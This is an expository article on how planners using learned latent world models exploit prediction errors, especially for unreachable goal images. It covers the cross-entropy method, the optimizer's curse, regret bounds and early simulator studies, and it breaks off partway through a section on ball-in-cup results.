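# How planners exploit errors in learned world models when a goal cannot be reached

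## How a planner uses a learned model to pursue a goal image

In model-based planning, a robot's control software uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict the results of many candidate actions. It sends only the most promising ones to the motors. Engineers can derive the model from the laws of mechanics or train a neural network on recordings. The trained network, called a world model, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Instead of programming the task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result, called the goal image. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that image.

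The planner ranks actions by their predicted outcomes, which may differ from the real ones. It can therefore choose actions that reach the goal only in the model's prediction. A goal is unreachable if no available action sequence can reach it from the current state within the time allowed, and any prediction that the planner will reach such a goal is false.

### Encoders, latent states and predictors

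A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, holds about 150,000 numbers. You, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* that the pixel-by-pixel difference between two such images is a poor measure of progress on a task, because large objects such as the robot's arm dominate it. A neural network called an encoder therefore turns each image into a more useful list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor then computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the encoder and predictor together a world model in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*

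A world model can be trained on recorded images and the actions taken between them, without rewards or task labels, so one model can serve many goals. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training step. It takes an image, the action that followed and the next image, encodes both images, and adjusts the predictor until its output for the first image and the action is close to the encoding of the second. Training corrects the predictor only on actions in the recordings, but a planner can try others.

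Four systems appear repeatedly in the experiments. Most are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that predict the latent state of a future image instead of its pixels.

- DINO-WM, which Zhou, Pan and colleagues introduced in *DINO-WM* (2024), keeps an existing image encoder called DINOv2 frozen and trains a predictor on its output, one vector for each patch of the image.
- LeWorldModel, or LeWM, from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues' *LeWorldModel* (2026), trains a small encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and compresses each image to 192 numbers.
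- JEPA-WM is the name that Terver and colleagues give to the whole family, and also the usual name for the tuned models they released, which combine a frozen encoder with an improved predictor.
- V-JEPA 2-AC adds an action-conditioned predictor to a video encoder. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its robot training used under 62 hours of unlabeled video, and it has controlled physical Franka arms.

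The simulated tasks are small. In Wall and TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. In PushT, a dot must push a T-shaped block into a given pose. In Cube, a robot arm must place a cube, and in Reacher, a two-joint arm must move into a given configuration.

### The goal image as a target

The encoder that processes the robot's camera image also processes the goal image. Its output is a fixed vector, z_goal, and the planner's task is to find actions that bring the predicted latent state to that vector. Suppose a plan consists of five blocks of actions, a₁ to a₅. The planner encodes the current image to get ẑ₀ and applies the predictor five times, feeding each output back in:

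ẑₖ = predictor(ẑₖ₋₁, aₖ), for k = 1 to 5.

The predicted cost of the plan is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal's:

predicted cost = ‖ẑ₅ − z_goal‖².

The planner computes the cost by subtracting the two lists number by number, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. If the latent state had only two numbers, with ẑ₅ = (1, 3) and z_goal = (2, 1), the cost would be 1 + 4 = 5. V-JEPA 2-AC instead uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

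This formula uses only the last predicted state, so it does not penalize a plan for knocking a cup off the table along the way unless the damage shows in that state.

After the plan has run, the encoder can map a new camera image to a latent state. The distance from that state to z_goal is the true cost. The plan's optimism is the true cost minus the predicted cost, so it is positive when the outcome is further from the goal than the model predicted. Agrawal and colleagues measure the same difference and call it the "model-simulator gap".

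### Searching with the cross-entropy method

There are far too many possible plans to try them all. If each action is two numbers, a plan of 25 actions is a point in a 50-dimensional space. The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches this space by repeated sampling. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) uses a common setting in which a plan consists of five blocks of five actions and the search runs as follows.

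1. Draw 300 candidate plans from a Gaussian distribution with a separate mean and spread for every number in the plan. At the start each mean is 0 and each spread is 1.
2. Run the world model on every candidate and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 candidates with the lowest predicted cost, the elites.
4. Set each mean to the average of the elites and each spread to their standard deviation, then return to step 1.

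After 30 iterations, the planner returns the final mean as its plan. *Back to the Features* (2025) points out that 25 actions need only five calls to the predictor, because the model predicts one latent state per block of actions. The whole search still evaluates 9,000 candidates with 45,000 predictions. The returned plan is an average of elites and may not be one of the candidates the planner scored, so the planner would have to run the model once more to find its predicted cost.

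Settings vary between studies. Maes and colleagues report up to 30 iterations for PushT and 10 for their other tasks. Terver and colleagues keep 10 elites instead of 30, and they found that such choices strongly affect success even when the world model is held fixed. They also rescale actions by the mean and standard deviation of the training data, which puts the first candidates roughly in the range of recorded actions. Later iterations can leave that range if actions outside it have low predicted costs, because a Gaussian is unbounded. Some planners impose a limit, such as the one for V-JEPA 2-AC, which caps the size of every sampled action.

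A toy problem makes one iteration concrete. A robot stands at position 0 on a line, the goal is position 1.5, and a plan is a single number a, the distance to move. The latent state is simply the position, and the model predicts that the robot will end at a. The predicted cost is then (a − 1.5)². Ten samples and three elites are enough here. Suppose the first draw, with mean 0 and spread 1, gives

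−1.3, −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4.

The three candidates with the lowest predicted costs are 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8, with costs of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49. Their average, 1.1, becomes the new mean. They deviate from it by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so their standard deviation, √(0.18/2) = 0.3, becomes the new spread. One iteration has lowered the predicted cost of the mean from 2.25 to 0.16. Most of the next ten samples will fall between 0.5 and 1.7, a range that includes the goal, and a few more rounds should bring the mean close to 1.5.

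If there is a barrier at position 1 but the training data included none, the model's predictions don't change, so the search still returns a plan near a = 1.5 with a predicted cost near 0. The robot stops at 1, so the true cost is 0.25 and the optimism is also about 0.25.

### Weighted averages and other searches

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples plans and scores them with the model, but it has no sharp line between elites and the rest. Each candidate receives a weight that shrinks exponentially with its predicted cost:

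wᵢ = exp(−cᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ/λ),

where cᵢ is the predicted cost of candidate i and λ is a constant that the user picks, the temperature. The new mean is the weighted average of all candidates. A small λ puts almost all the weight on the cheapest plan, and a large one spreads it evenly. On the ten samples above, with λ = 0.5, the candidate 1.4 receives 42 percent of the weight, 1.1 receives 31 percent and 0.8 receives 16 percent. The new mean is 1.11, almost the same as with CEM. The basic form of MPPI leaves the spread of the samples fixed, while some versions refit it at every iteration. Implementations also differ in what they execute. The MPPI planner released with JEPA-WM carries out one of the sampled plans instead of their mean, according to Tian and colleagues.

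Because the model is a neural network, a planner can also compute how the predicted cost changes with each action and improve a single plan by gradient descent, which takes fewer runs of the model. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless got better results with DINO-WM from CEM than from gradient descent. Terver and colleagues found that gradient methods did well on some arm-reaching tasks but very poorly on navigation through a door.

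None of these searches can report that no plan exists. Each minimizes the predicted cost over the plans it tries and returns the result, even when the final cost is large. Terver and colleagues acknowledge that the optimization has no theoretical guarantee that a plan is feasible, and that "trajectory optimization" would be a more accurate name. A designer can stop the robot when the predicted cost exceeds a threshold. In the barrier example, however, the predicted cost falls almost to zero, so this check would not stop the robot.

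### Execution with and without replanning

The simplest way to use a plan is to carry out all of its actions in order and then look at the result. In *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues used CEM to search for a plan towards a goal image, then ran the best sequence on a real robot arm without correcting it along the way. Without replanning, the outcome depends on a single search, so this is the clearest test of whether that search found a working plan.

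With replanning, the robot carries out only the first part of the plan, records a new image and searches again from there. Control engineers call this model-predictive control (MPC). Systems differ widely in how many actions they execute before searching again. V-JEPA 2-AC executes one action. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, execute one block of five actions. The LeWM protocol executes all 25, so its limit of 50 actions on most tasks allows two searches.

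Replanning helps because prediction errors accumulate. Each prediction after the first starts from the previous one's output, so by the fifth the predicted latent state may be far from the real one. Replanning from a new image resets the starting point, but it takes more computing time. Agrawal and colleagues report that CEM with DINO-WM took from a few minutes to over half an hour to plan one stretch of PushT on a single graphics processor, depending on the number of samples. Maes and colleagues complete a full LeWM search in under a second.

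The model and the goal stay the same when a new image arrives. In the barrier example, the robot is now at position 1 and the planner searches again. The model predicts that a move of 0.5 will reach the goal, the robot pushes against the barrier, and the planner repeats the search from the next image. Unless another rule stops it, this cycle continues until time runs out.

### Goals that no plan can reach

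Whether a goal is reachable depends on the available actions, the current state and the time allowed, and any one of these can make it unreachable.

Some goal images show states that are physically impossible to reach from any starting position, such as a cube hanging unsupported in mid-air or a tool beyond the arm's reach.

Other goals are possible in general but cannot be reached from the present state. For example, if someone closes the door between the two rooms, the dot cannot get to the far room because it has no action that opens the door. An image of the dot in the far room still shows an ordinary scene, which may even appear in the training data.

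An irreversible event can make a goal unreachable partway through a task. For example, a robot may be able to place a glass on a shelf until the glass falls and breaks. The goal image then shows an intact glass that no action can restore. The planner keeps the same target vector, so its cost formula does not reflect that the goal has become unreachable.

A goal can also be unreachable only because time is too short. The planner's horizon, the number of steps it imagines ahead, is different from the time limit of the whole trial. You et al. tested LeWM in TwoRoom on goals that lay 75 recorded steps from the start. Each plan covered 25 steps, but the agent had 150 steps to arrive. It could therefore reach such a goal by replanning, provided each plan made some progress. With a trial limit of 25 steps, a goal that needs 75 would be unreachable. For PushT, Terver et al. avoided the issue by choosing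 start and goal states that one plan can connect, because their planners did not solve longer versions well.

Most published success rates are measured on goals chosen to be reachable. Maes and colleagues take the start and the goal from the same recorded trajectory, with the goal several steps later, so at least one successful sequence of actions is known. Zhou and colleagues sample PushT targets that can be reached within 25 steps.

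A goal can be reachable but missing from the training data. The model may then predict poorly there, even though the robot could reach it easily. Zhang and colleagues removed every training episode that entered one corner of TwoRoom, but left the corner itself open. They trained a LeWM model on the remaining episodes and used it to plan towards goals in that corner. In one comparison, the agent succeeded in 37 percent of trials, against 87 percent with a model that had lost the same amount of data at random. Success rose to 56 percent when the researchers also trained the predictor on transitions encountered during the trials.

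New data can therefore fill a gap in coverage but cannot make a blocked goal reachable. A goal image can also be thoroughly familiar and still be unreachable, as in the closed-door example. A detector of unfamiliar images would flag the corner but might miss the far room.

### Three causes of failure

When a robot fails to reach a reachable goal, the cause may be inaccurate predictions, a poor distance measure or an inadequate search. These problems have very different remedies, so it matters which one caused the failure.

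The model's predictions can be wrong. On a simulated task of picking an object out of a bin, Terver and colleagues decoded the model's predicted latent states into images. The images showed the arm lifting the object, but in the simulator the arm moved to the target without it. This error appears as positive optimism, because the outcome is further from the goal than the model predicted.

The latent distance can rank outcomes badly even when every prediction is right. You et al. placed the dot at positions all over TwoRoom, encoded the resulting images and compared their latent distance to the goal with the length of the walk there. For one pair of start and goal, the rank correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole room. Some places far from the goal had a much smaller latent distance to it than their surroundings did, and the agent got stuck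 in them. A measure based on paths through neighbouring latent states worked better. It kept its advantage when the simulator replaced the learned predictor, so prediction error cannot be the only reason the latent distance did worse.

The search can also miss a good plan that the model would have scored correctly. Maes and colleagues note that CEM has no guarantee of finding the global optimum. For example, in the toy problem with the barrier removed and the goal moved to position 10, the three best of ten samples lie on average about one spread above the mean, and their own spread is about half the old one. The mean advances by roughly 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and stops near 2, far short of the goal, even though the model and the distance are both perfect and the plan a = 10 was available. Terver and colleagues saw a similar failure with gradient descent on Wall, where some searches drove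 the agent to the edge of the image, a local minimum of the predicted cost.

When the goal is unreachable, the robot would fail to arrive even without these causes, but they still determine what it does instead. With accurate predictions and a thorough search, the planner would find that every plan has a cost above zero and would pick the attainable outcome nearest to the goal in latent distance, which may not be a sensible place to end up. The predicted cost can fall close to zero only if the model mispredicts or the encoder gives the goal and some attainable scene almost the same latent state. In the second case the true cost is also close to zero, so optimism, which compares only the predicted and true costs, does not reveal the failure.

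## Why the search favours actions the model misjudges

A world model can be right on average and still mislead a planner. The planner keeps the plan with the best predicted outcome, so an error that makes a plan look better than it is also makes the planner more likely to keep it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed the same effect in business decisions. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if no individual estimate is biased.

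The effect is easy to overlook. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade. All but two fitted a model to data and used it to estimate the benefit of a decision rule, a method prone to this kind of optimism. A latent planner is in a similar position because it uses one model both to select a plan and to estimate how well it will do.

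### The most favourable of many errors

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for values that also holds for costs. Let A be the plan the planner selects and B the plan with the lowest true cost. A's predicted cost is no higher than B's, because the planner selected A, and A's true cost is no lower than B's, because B's is the lowest. A's optimism, its true cost minus its predicted cost, is therefore at least as large as B's. If the predictions for each plan are right on average, B's optimism averages zero, so A's averages zero or more.

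How far the model underestimates the selected plan's cost depends on the number of plans compared. Suppose that all plans have the same true cost and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The search then selects the plan with the most favourable error. Smith and Winkler put the average size of that error at 0.85σ for three options and 1.54σ for ten. It is about 2.9σ for the 300 candidates of one CEM iteration and about 3.8σ for the 9,000 candidates of a full search. If every plan has a true cost of 4 and σ is 1, the best of 300 will have a predicted cost of about 1.1 on average. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation σ√(2 log N) for N candidates, which gives 3.4σ and 4.3σ. These values are somewhat too high, but the formula shows how slowly the bias grows with N.

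The bias is largest when the options' true values are equal. When one option is clearly better than the others, errors seldom change the choice, and the bias shrinks. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that, for three options with equally spaced true values, the average disappointment is 0.54σ if the spacing is σ and 0.21σ if it is 2σ. The original paper gave 0.22σ and 0.05σ because of a simulation error, so the bias shrinks less than first reported when the options really differ.

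Errors that all candidates share cancel out of the comparison, so σ stands only for the part that differs between them. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, executed planner candidates in simulators and compared true with predicted costs. Between 35 and 83 percent of the variance of the cost error came from an offset shared by all candidates from the same starting state. The shared proportion may differ in other models and when error is measured on latent states instead of costs. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) attributes 49 to 76 percent of the prediction error at five steps to the part that depends on the action. Shared error still matters to a designer who uses the predicted cost as a stopping rule. If the model underestimates the cost of every plan by 2, the planner picks the same plan, but its predicted cost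 may now fall below the threshold.

### Why CEM's samples are not independent

The figures for 300 and 9,000 candidates assume independent errors, but CEM violates this assumption in two ways that have opposite effects. First, similar plans lead to similar predictions and so to similar errors. Late in a search, when the samples are close together, 300 candidates give far fewer than 300 independent chances of a favourable error. Second, each iteration samples around the plans that scored best in the previous one. If those plans scored well because of favourable errors, the new samples start from those errors and can find larger ones.

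The second effect can be much larger than the first. In one example, a plan has 50 numbers, the true cost is the same everywhere, and the error becomes steadily more favourable in one direction that involves all 50 numbers equally. The best tenth of a normal sample averages about 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, so the first iteration moves the search 1.75σ towards more favourable errors. The spread of each number shrinks by only about one percent, so the next iteration moves the search almost as far again. After three iterations and 900 candidates, the mean plan has an optimism of about 5σ, more than the best of 9,000 independent draws. In the previous section's toy problem, which had only one number, the spread halved each time and the search stalled.

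Jia and colleagues derive their results for a fixed set of candidates, so they treat the results as predictions to test on CEM, not as guarantees.

### How much of a predicted advantage is real

Candidates usually differ in true cost as well, so part of the selected plan's lead is genuine. Suppose that their true costs vary around the average with spread s, and that the model adds independent errors with mean 0 and spread σ. The predicted costs then have variance s² + σ². Their covariance with the true costs is s², because the errors are unrelated to the true costs. The best straight-line forecast of true cost from predicted cost has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance:

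real share = s² / (s² + σ²).

If both the true costs and the errors are normal, this line gives the average true cost at every predicted cost. When the model predicts a cost 10 units below that of the average candidate, the plan's true cost is lower by 10 times the real share, on average, and the rest of the predicted difference is error in the plan's favour. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calls the same ratio reliability and applies it to panels that judge job applicants or research papers.

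The share is 80 percent when s is twice σ, 50 percent when s equals σ, and 10 percent when s is a third of σ. When s equals σ, the best of 300 independent candidates has a predicted cost about 4.1σ below the average candidate's, and a true cost about 2σ below. The search still helps a good deal, but the improvement is half what the model predicts.

A user who knew s and σ could correct the forecast by moving every predicted cost towards the average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind, which removes the average disappointment. But if σ is the same for all candidates, the correction preserves their order, so the planner still picks the same plan.

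The share can fall as a search proceeds. The first population contains good and bad plans, so s is large. Later candidates resemble one another, and once their true costs are nearly equal, their ranking depends mainly on the model's errors, unless the errors have shrunk just as much. Lu and colleagues expect this in the final CEM population, where many candidates are almost tied and the planner picks the one with the most optimistic prediction. They also found that adding candidates soon stopped improving the choice when the model scored them, but kept helping when the simulator supplied the outcomes.

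An obstacle can reduce the share s to zero. In the earlier example, with a barrier at position 1 and a goal at 1.5, every plan with a ≥ 1 leaves the robot at the barrier, with a true cost of 0.25. Among these plans, s is 0 and any difference in predicted cost is entirely due to error.

### When every plan falls short of the goal

For an unreachable goal, a stronger result holds, and it needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Let D_min be the smallest true cost that any available plan attains. No plan can have a true cost below D_min, so for every plan

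optimism = true cost − predicted cost ≥ D_min − predicted cost.

If a plan's predicted cost is below D_min, the right-hand side is positive and the model has underestimated the plan's cost by at least that amount. In the barrier example, D_min is 0.25 and the plan a = 1.2 has a predicted cost of 0.09, so its optimism must be at least 0.16, and it is exactly 0.16. If the goal is reachable, D_min is close to zero, so a low predicted cost may be correct.

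The planner's behaviour depends on whether the model predicts a cost below D_min for any plan. Suppose first that it does not, for example because the model has learned about the barrier and predicts position 1 for every longer move. The search then ends with a predicted cost of 0.25, the robot drives up to the barrier, and the remaining cost shows that it will not reach the goal. In general, when no plan has a predicted cost below D_min, the planner chooses the plan that gets closest to the goal, provided that the model also ranks the best plans correctly.

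If the model contains such a plan, whether the search finds it depends on where the plan lies and how large the region around it is compared with the spread of the samples. A single sample from a narrow region may have little effect, because CEM averages it with 29 other elites. But any plan with a predicted cost below D_min outranks every plan whose cost the model predicts correctly, because a correctly predicted cost is never below D_min.

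When the goal is reachable, the planner will choose a genuine plan with a predicted cost of 0.02 over a false plan with a predicted cost of 0.1. If D_min is 0.25, no such genuine plan exists, so the planner chooses the false one. This is a reason to expect more false predictions of success when the goal is unreachable, even though the model is no worse.

The distance to the goal also matters. If all candidates end at D_min and their errors are independent, the best of 9,000 has a predicted cost of roughly D_min − 3.8σ, which reaches zero when D_min is about 3.8σ. Ordinary errors can therefore make a goal just out of reach look attainable, but a distant goal requires a much larger error. This argument does not apply when the encoder hardly distinguishes the goal from an attainable scene, because D_min is then close to zero.

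The more of a robot's goals are unreachable, the less a user can trust a prediction of success. In an invented example, a planner predicts success for 90 of 100 reachable goals and attains 80 of those 90. It also predicts success for 40 of 100 unreachable goals and attains none.

| Share of unreachable goals | Predicted successes per 100 goals | Real successes among them | Predictions that come true |
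|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| 10% | 85 | 72 | 85% |
| 50% | 65 | 40 | 62% |
| 90% | 45 | 8 | 18% |

The model and the planner are the same in every row. A benchmark with only reachable goals corresponds to the first row. A robot that retries its failures moves down the table, because the goals it reaches drop out and the unreachable ones remain. If 10 of 100 goals are unreachable and the first attempt reaches 72, then 10 of the remaining 28, or 36 percent, are unreachable.

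### A bound on the damage

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, a different team from the You et al. of the previous section, prove a limit on how much a wrong model can cost the planner. They compare the selected plan A with the truly best plan B. The regret is the true cost of A minus the true cost of B. Let g be the largest gap, in either direction, between predicted and true cost over all candidates. Then

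true(A) ≤ predicted(A) + g ≤ predicted(B) + g ≤ true(B) + 2g,

so the regret is at most 2g. The first and last steps hold because no gap exceeds g, and the middle step holds because the planner preferred A.

When the goal is unreachable, the true cost of B is D_min, so the robot ends at most 2g farther from the goal than the closest it could get. By the same reasoning, the predicted cost of A is within g of D_min, so it can be near zero only if g is at least roughly as large as D_min.

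The bound is tight. If two plans have true costs of 1.0 and 1.2 and the model errs by 0.1 in opposite directions, both have a predicted cost of 1.1, and the planner may choose the worse one. The proof also assumes that the search finds the lowest predicted cost. If it returns a plan whose predicted cost is η above the lowest, the bound becomes 2g + η.

The planner can still choose well when g is large. If the model underestimates every plan's cost by 5, g is 5, but the planner still picks the best plan. Lu and colleagues therefore shift and rescale all the predicted costs by the same amounts before taking the largest gap. Twice the smallest gap this can leave also bounds the regret. This bound is never larger than 2g and is often smaller, which contradicts the claim by You, Zhang and colleagues that no quantity smaller than g governs regret. For independent random errors and a fixed set of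 N candidates, Jia and colleagues bound the average regret by 2σ√(2 log N), or 6.8σ for 300 candidates.

### Holes, and why average error does not reveal them

So far σ has described errors of one typical size, but a model can also be accurate in most places and badly wrong in a few. *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws this distinction within Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimizes it. The optimizer's curse is the "regressional" form, in which the measure contains noise. In the "extremal" form, which is harder to anticipate, optimization leads to cases unlike those on which the measure worked, and the measure can stop tracking the real aim altogether.

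You, Zhang and colleagues use the word hole for a plan of this second kind. A hole has a lower predicted cost than the truly best plan and a much higher true cost. They define hole depth as the largest amount by which the model underestimates the cost of any candidate, which is the largest optimism. Their second bound follows from the definitions. The true cost of A is its predicted cost plus its optimism, and its predicted cost is at most that of B. Hence

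regret ≤ (predicted cost of B − true cost of B) + hole depth.

The first term is an overestimate, and it can do harm because a planner passes over the best plan if the model makes that plan look worse than it is. The inference that only underestimates do harm is therefore wrong.

Developers usually monitor the average squared prediction error on recorded data, but that average does not limit how much the model can underestimate an action's cost. One reason is that the planner can try actions that the recordings lack. In the barrier example, the model can have zero training error because none of the data involve the barrier. The robot stops at 1 whether the goal is at 1.5 or 11, so the model underestimates the cost of reaching for the goal by 0.25 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

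Averaging can also hide rare errors on recorded transitions. An error of 10 on one transition in a million adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, but a planner whose search leads to that transition incurs the full error every time. You, Zhang and colleagues state the general rule that if the planner visits no kind of transition more than w times as often as it occurs in the recordings, the mean squared error on the transitions it visits is at most w times the training error. For transitions absent from the data, w is infinite, so the rule gives no limit. Squaring also removes the sign, so the average treats a harmless overestimate of a bad plan the same as a dangerous underestimate.

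They conclude that the correlation between prediction error and success must tend to zero. This does not follow, since a model that predicts recorded data better may also extrapolate better. Their experiments on reachable goals in PushT and TwoRoom did find a rank correlation of only 0.02 between validation error and success. Three PushT models with similar validation errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, had success rates from 78 to 92 percent. But the sample was small, with three training runs per setting. Lu and colleagues compared 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, again with reachable goals. The improvement in the planner's choices had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reduction in average prediction error, and 0.82 with the reduction in the error that can reorder candidates. Average error is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to planning.

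In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) varied an expert's PushT plan along two directions and plotted the latent cost that LeWM, a trained world model, predicted for each variant. The plot showed a second low-cost region away from the expert's plan. When they decoded the predicted end state there into a description of the scene, it did not match the goal. This mismatch suggests that LeWM misjudges the plans in that region, but the decoder is also a learned network, so only executing them could confirm this.

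### An affine model with the wrong gain

You, Zhang and colleagues also state in a lemma that a model without nonlinearity has no holes. Such a model, called affine, predicts the next latent state as a fixed matrix times the current state, plus another fixed matrix times the action, plus a constant. The squared distance to the goal is then a quadratic function of the plan, shaped like a single bowl with no separate false minima. They base the lemma on this shape.

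A small example shows the problem with that conclusion. Suppose a robot moves only half as far as commanded, so that a command a takes it to position 0.5a, while the model predicts position a. The model is affine, but its gain, the size of the response to an action, is twice the true one. With the goal at 1.5, the predicted cost is a bowl whose only minimum is 0, at a = 1.5. The planner chooses that command, and the robot stops at 0.75, with a true cost of 0.5625. The command a = 3 would have reached the goal exactly, but the planner rejects it because its predicted cost is 2.25. The hole depth, by the published definition, is 0.75, which occurs at a = 1.

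The proof in the appendix also requires the model to fit the data exactly, which rules out any wrong gain that would show up in the recordings, but this is still not enough. In a variant of the example, a ledge replaces the barrier at position 1, and any longer move sends the robot down a slope to −1. If the recordings contain only moves up to 1, the affine model "position = a" fits them perfectly. It predicts that a = 1.5 reaches the goal, but the robot lands at −1 with a true cost of 6.25, whereas stopping at the ledge would have cost 0.25. The failure comes from a nonlinearity in the world that the model lacks. An affine model is safe from holes if the world is also affine and the data vary enough to determine every coefficient.

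A trained model's predicted response to a change in action may be wrong more in direction than in size. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* reports gains of 1.007 and 1.048 for two models on TwoRoom, close to the correct value of 1. But the cosines between the predicted and true effects of changing the action were only 0.43 and 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Both models predicted these effects with more error than a model that predicted no effect.

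### Following the slope of optimism

Gradient descent changes the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split this direction into two parts. Since predicted cost equals true cost minus optimism,

−∇(predicted cost) = −∇(true cost) + ∇(optimism),

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the actions. Each update therefore follows a direction that improves the real outcome, plus a direction that makes the model more optimistic.

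In the barrier example, the prediction is correct at a = 0.5, so lengthening the move lowers the true cost as fast as the predicted cost. At a = 1.2 the robot is already against the barrier, so the true cost no longer changes with a. The predicted cost still falls at a rate of 0.6 per unit, entirely because optimism rises. A planner that uses only the predicted cost cannot detect that the true cost stopped falling at a = 1. Liu and colleagues saw a similar change in simulated maze navigation, where long gradient searches kept lowering the predicted error after the executed error had stopped falling.

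The search ends where the predicted cost is flat. There, true cost and optimism have the same slope, which need not be zero. In the example with the wrong gain, the true cost at a = 1.5 still falls by 0.75 per unit as the command grows. Optimism falls at the same rate, so the planner stops short of the goal.

A small model error can have a steep slope. For example, the error 0.01·sin(100a) never exceeds 0.01, which would rarely matter when a planner compares a few distinct plans, but its slope reaches 1. This is one reason Liu and colleagues treat ranking given plans and improving a plan by gradients as separate abilities of a model. CEM computes no gradients, but its mean also moves towards samples with better predicted outcomes, so it too is drawn to overly optimistic predictions when the error changes steadily over a wide range of actions. Fine ripples like the sine error affect CEM less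 while its samples are widely spread.

### How common holes are

The theory shows that holes can exist and that a search can find them, but not how often this happens. Both g and hole depth are maxima over all candidate plans, so measuring them exactly would require executing every plan. Executing a sample gives only a lower bound on hole depth. The bounds also don't include a hole's width, which matters as much as its depth because a search can miss a deep but narrow hole.

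A designer also cannot calculate in advance how long a search can run before it starts to do harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this is true of imperfect objectives in general. For a planner in a simulator, researchers can find that point afterwards by executing the plan from each iteration. Tian and colleagues did this for 13 combinations of model, task and planner with reachable goals, and the adversarial rate ranged from 0 to 68 percent.

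The bounds also cover only the latent distance to the goal at the end of a plan, not what the robot does on the way. One plan may leave the robot resting against a barrier while another with the same regret drives it into the barrier at full speed.

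## Early simulator studies in which the imagined motion can be inspected

People can learn little about what a model has predicted by reading a latent state of 192 numbers. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups studied networks that instead predict physical quantities, such as pressures, positions and joint angles. The predictions of these networks can be drawn beside the real motion to see where the two differ. Most of these studies score a plan by its reward, which the planner maximizes, so positive optimism means that the predicted reward exceeds the true one. All the numbers below are for reachable goals.

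### A reactor plan with abrupt valve movements

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues planned the operation of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task was to raise the product rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour, with the pressure at 2,850 kPa and one substance at 63 percent of the outflow. The planner minimized the distance between the predicted measurements and these three targets, much as a latent planner minimizes the distance to z_goal. Conventional controllers can make this transition, so the goal was reachable.

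The model was a recurrent network trained on about 500,000 steps of operation under those controllers. The search started from the controllers' plan and changed it over 10,000 iterations of Adam, a gradient method. The plan covered 30 hours in 300 steps, with one number for each of the three valves at each step, or 900 numbers in total. It ran without replanning.

The valve signals in the optimized plan jumped abruptly. The measurements in the simulated plant differed widely from the predictions, and the pressure exceeded its limit. The main text gives that limit as 300 kPa and the appendix gives it as 3,000 kPa, but the appendix must be right because the target was 2,850 kPa. The conventional controllers probably never moved the valves this way, which would put the plan outside the training distribution.

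The broken limit is weaker evidence of model error than the gap between the two sets of measurements, because the objective, as the appendix describes it, contained only distances to the targets and no separate term for the limit. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, objected that the method addresses the reliability of the model but never really considers the safety of the system.

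Boney and colleagues also compared predicted and true rewards during the search on two standard tasks. On Cartpole, where one motor must swing up a pole and balance it, the optimizers did not exploit the model. On Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints, the model predicted far more reward for Adam's plans than they received. It also overestimated the reward for CEM's plans, but by less.

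They attribute the contrast to the number of controls, but the reactor had only three, and the search space also grows with the length of the plan. At the usual horizons, a plan has 25 numbers on Cartpole (25 steps) and 180 on Half-cheetah (30 steps), compared with 900 for the reactor. The Cartpole model was also very accurate after a few episodes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of search size from that of model quality.

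Even with replanning, gradient search with Adam failed completely on Half-cheetah because it drove the simulator into unstable states, while CEM earned an average total reward of 10,955. A penalty on unfamiliar trajectories raised CEM's average to 12,967, which suggests that exploitation had been lowering CEM's reward too, though each average has a standard deviation of about 3,000. Boney and colleagues expect replanning to make exploitation worse in one respect, because each search starts from the previous solution and a plan therefore goes through more rounds of optimization before the robot acts on it.

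### A ball that passes through the cup

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how well the planner would do with a perfect model. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) compared learned models with the true simulator on five other simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball on a string in a cup, walking, and keeping a humanoid on its feet. They trained ensembles of five networks on 500 recorded episodes per task. The planner, CEM, ran one iteration per search with 200 or 500 samples and replanned 50 or 100 times a second. They tuned its settings on the true simulator and reused them with the learned models, which slightly favours the simulator.

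On four tasks, planning with the learned models earned only a little less reward than planning with the simulator. In the cup task, however, the planner often tried to send the ball straight through the solid cup.

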